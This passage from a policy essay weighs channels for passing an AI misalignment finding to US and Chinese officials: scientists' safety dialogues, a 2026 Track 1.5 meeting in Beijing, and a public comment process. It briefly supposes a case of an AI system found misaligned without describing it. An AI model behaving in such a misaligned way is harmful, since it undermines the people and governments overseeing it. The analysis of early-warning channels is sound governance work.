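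At a meeting of scientists, a finding of misalignment could be passed on with little distortion, because everyone present could understand it. But scientists have no authority over armed forces or companies, and neither government has publicly adopted the red lines. Some influence may come through individuals such as Bengio, who also advises the UN. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) call such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and offer organisers advice based on earlier Track 2 work. Their hope is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that governments have changed their policies.

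Track 1.5 talks could in principle combine scientific knowledge with access to officials. About 40 people met in Beijing in August 2026 for a dialogue run by the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, and discussed possible cooperation on AI among other subjects, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said such meetings can pass assessments and workable proposals to decision-making departments. The published description of those attending mentions Chinese officials, academics and business figures, but no AI developers who could have explained the finding in the example, and no soldiers who could have heard it.

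Kimmel suggests a simpler way to get such findings to negotiators. Washington would ask for public comments for the AI talks, as it did before the Board of Trade began its work, and include a question about early warning signs. A company could then submit its result without first interesting an intelligence agency. If the company agreed to publish the result, Chinese officials could read it too.
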